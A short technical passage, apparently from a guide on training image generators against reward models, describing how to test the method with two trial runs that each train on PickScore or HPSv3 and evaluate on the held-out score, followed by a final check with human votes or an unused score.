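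A developer who wants to train with both PickScore and HPSv3 can still test the method beforehand with two trial runs. One trains with PickScore but not HPSv3 and is evaluated with HPSv3, and the other swaps the two scores. If the held-out score improves in both runs, the developer has some reason to trust the method when the final run uses both scores. The final model still needs its own test, with human votes or a score that none of the runs used.
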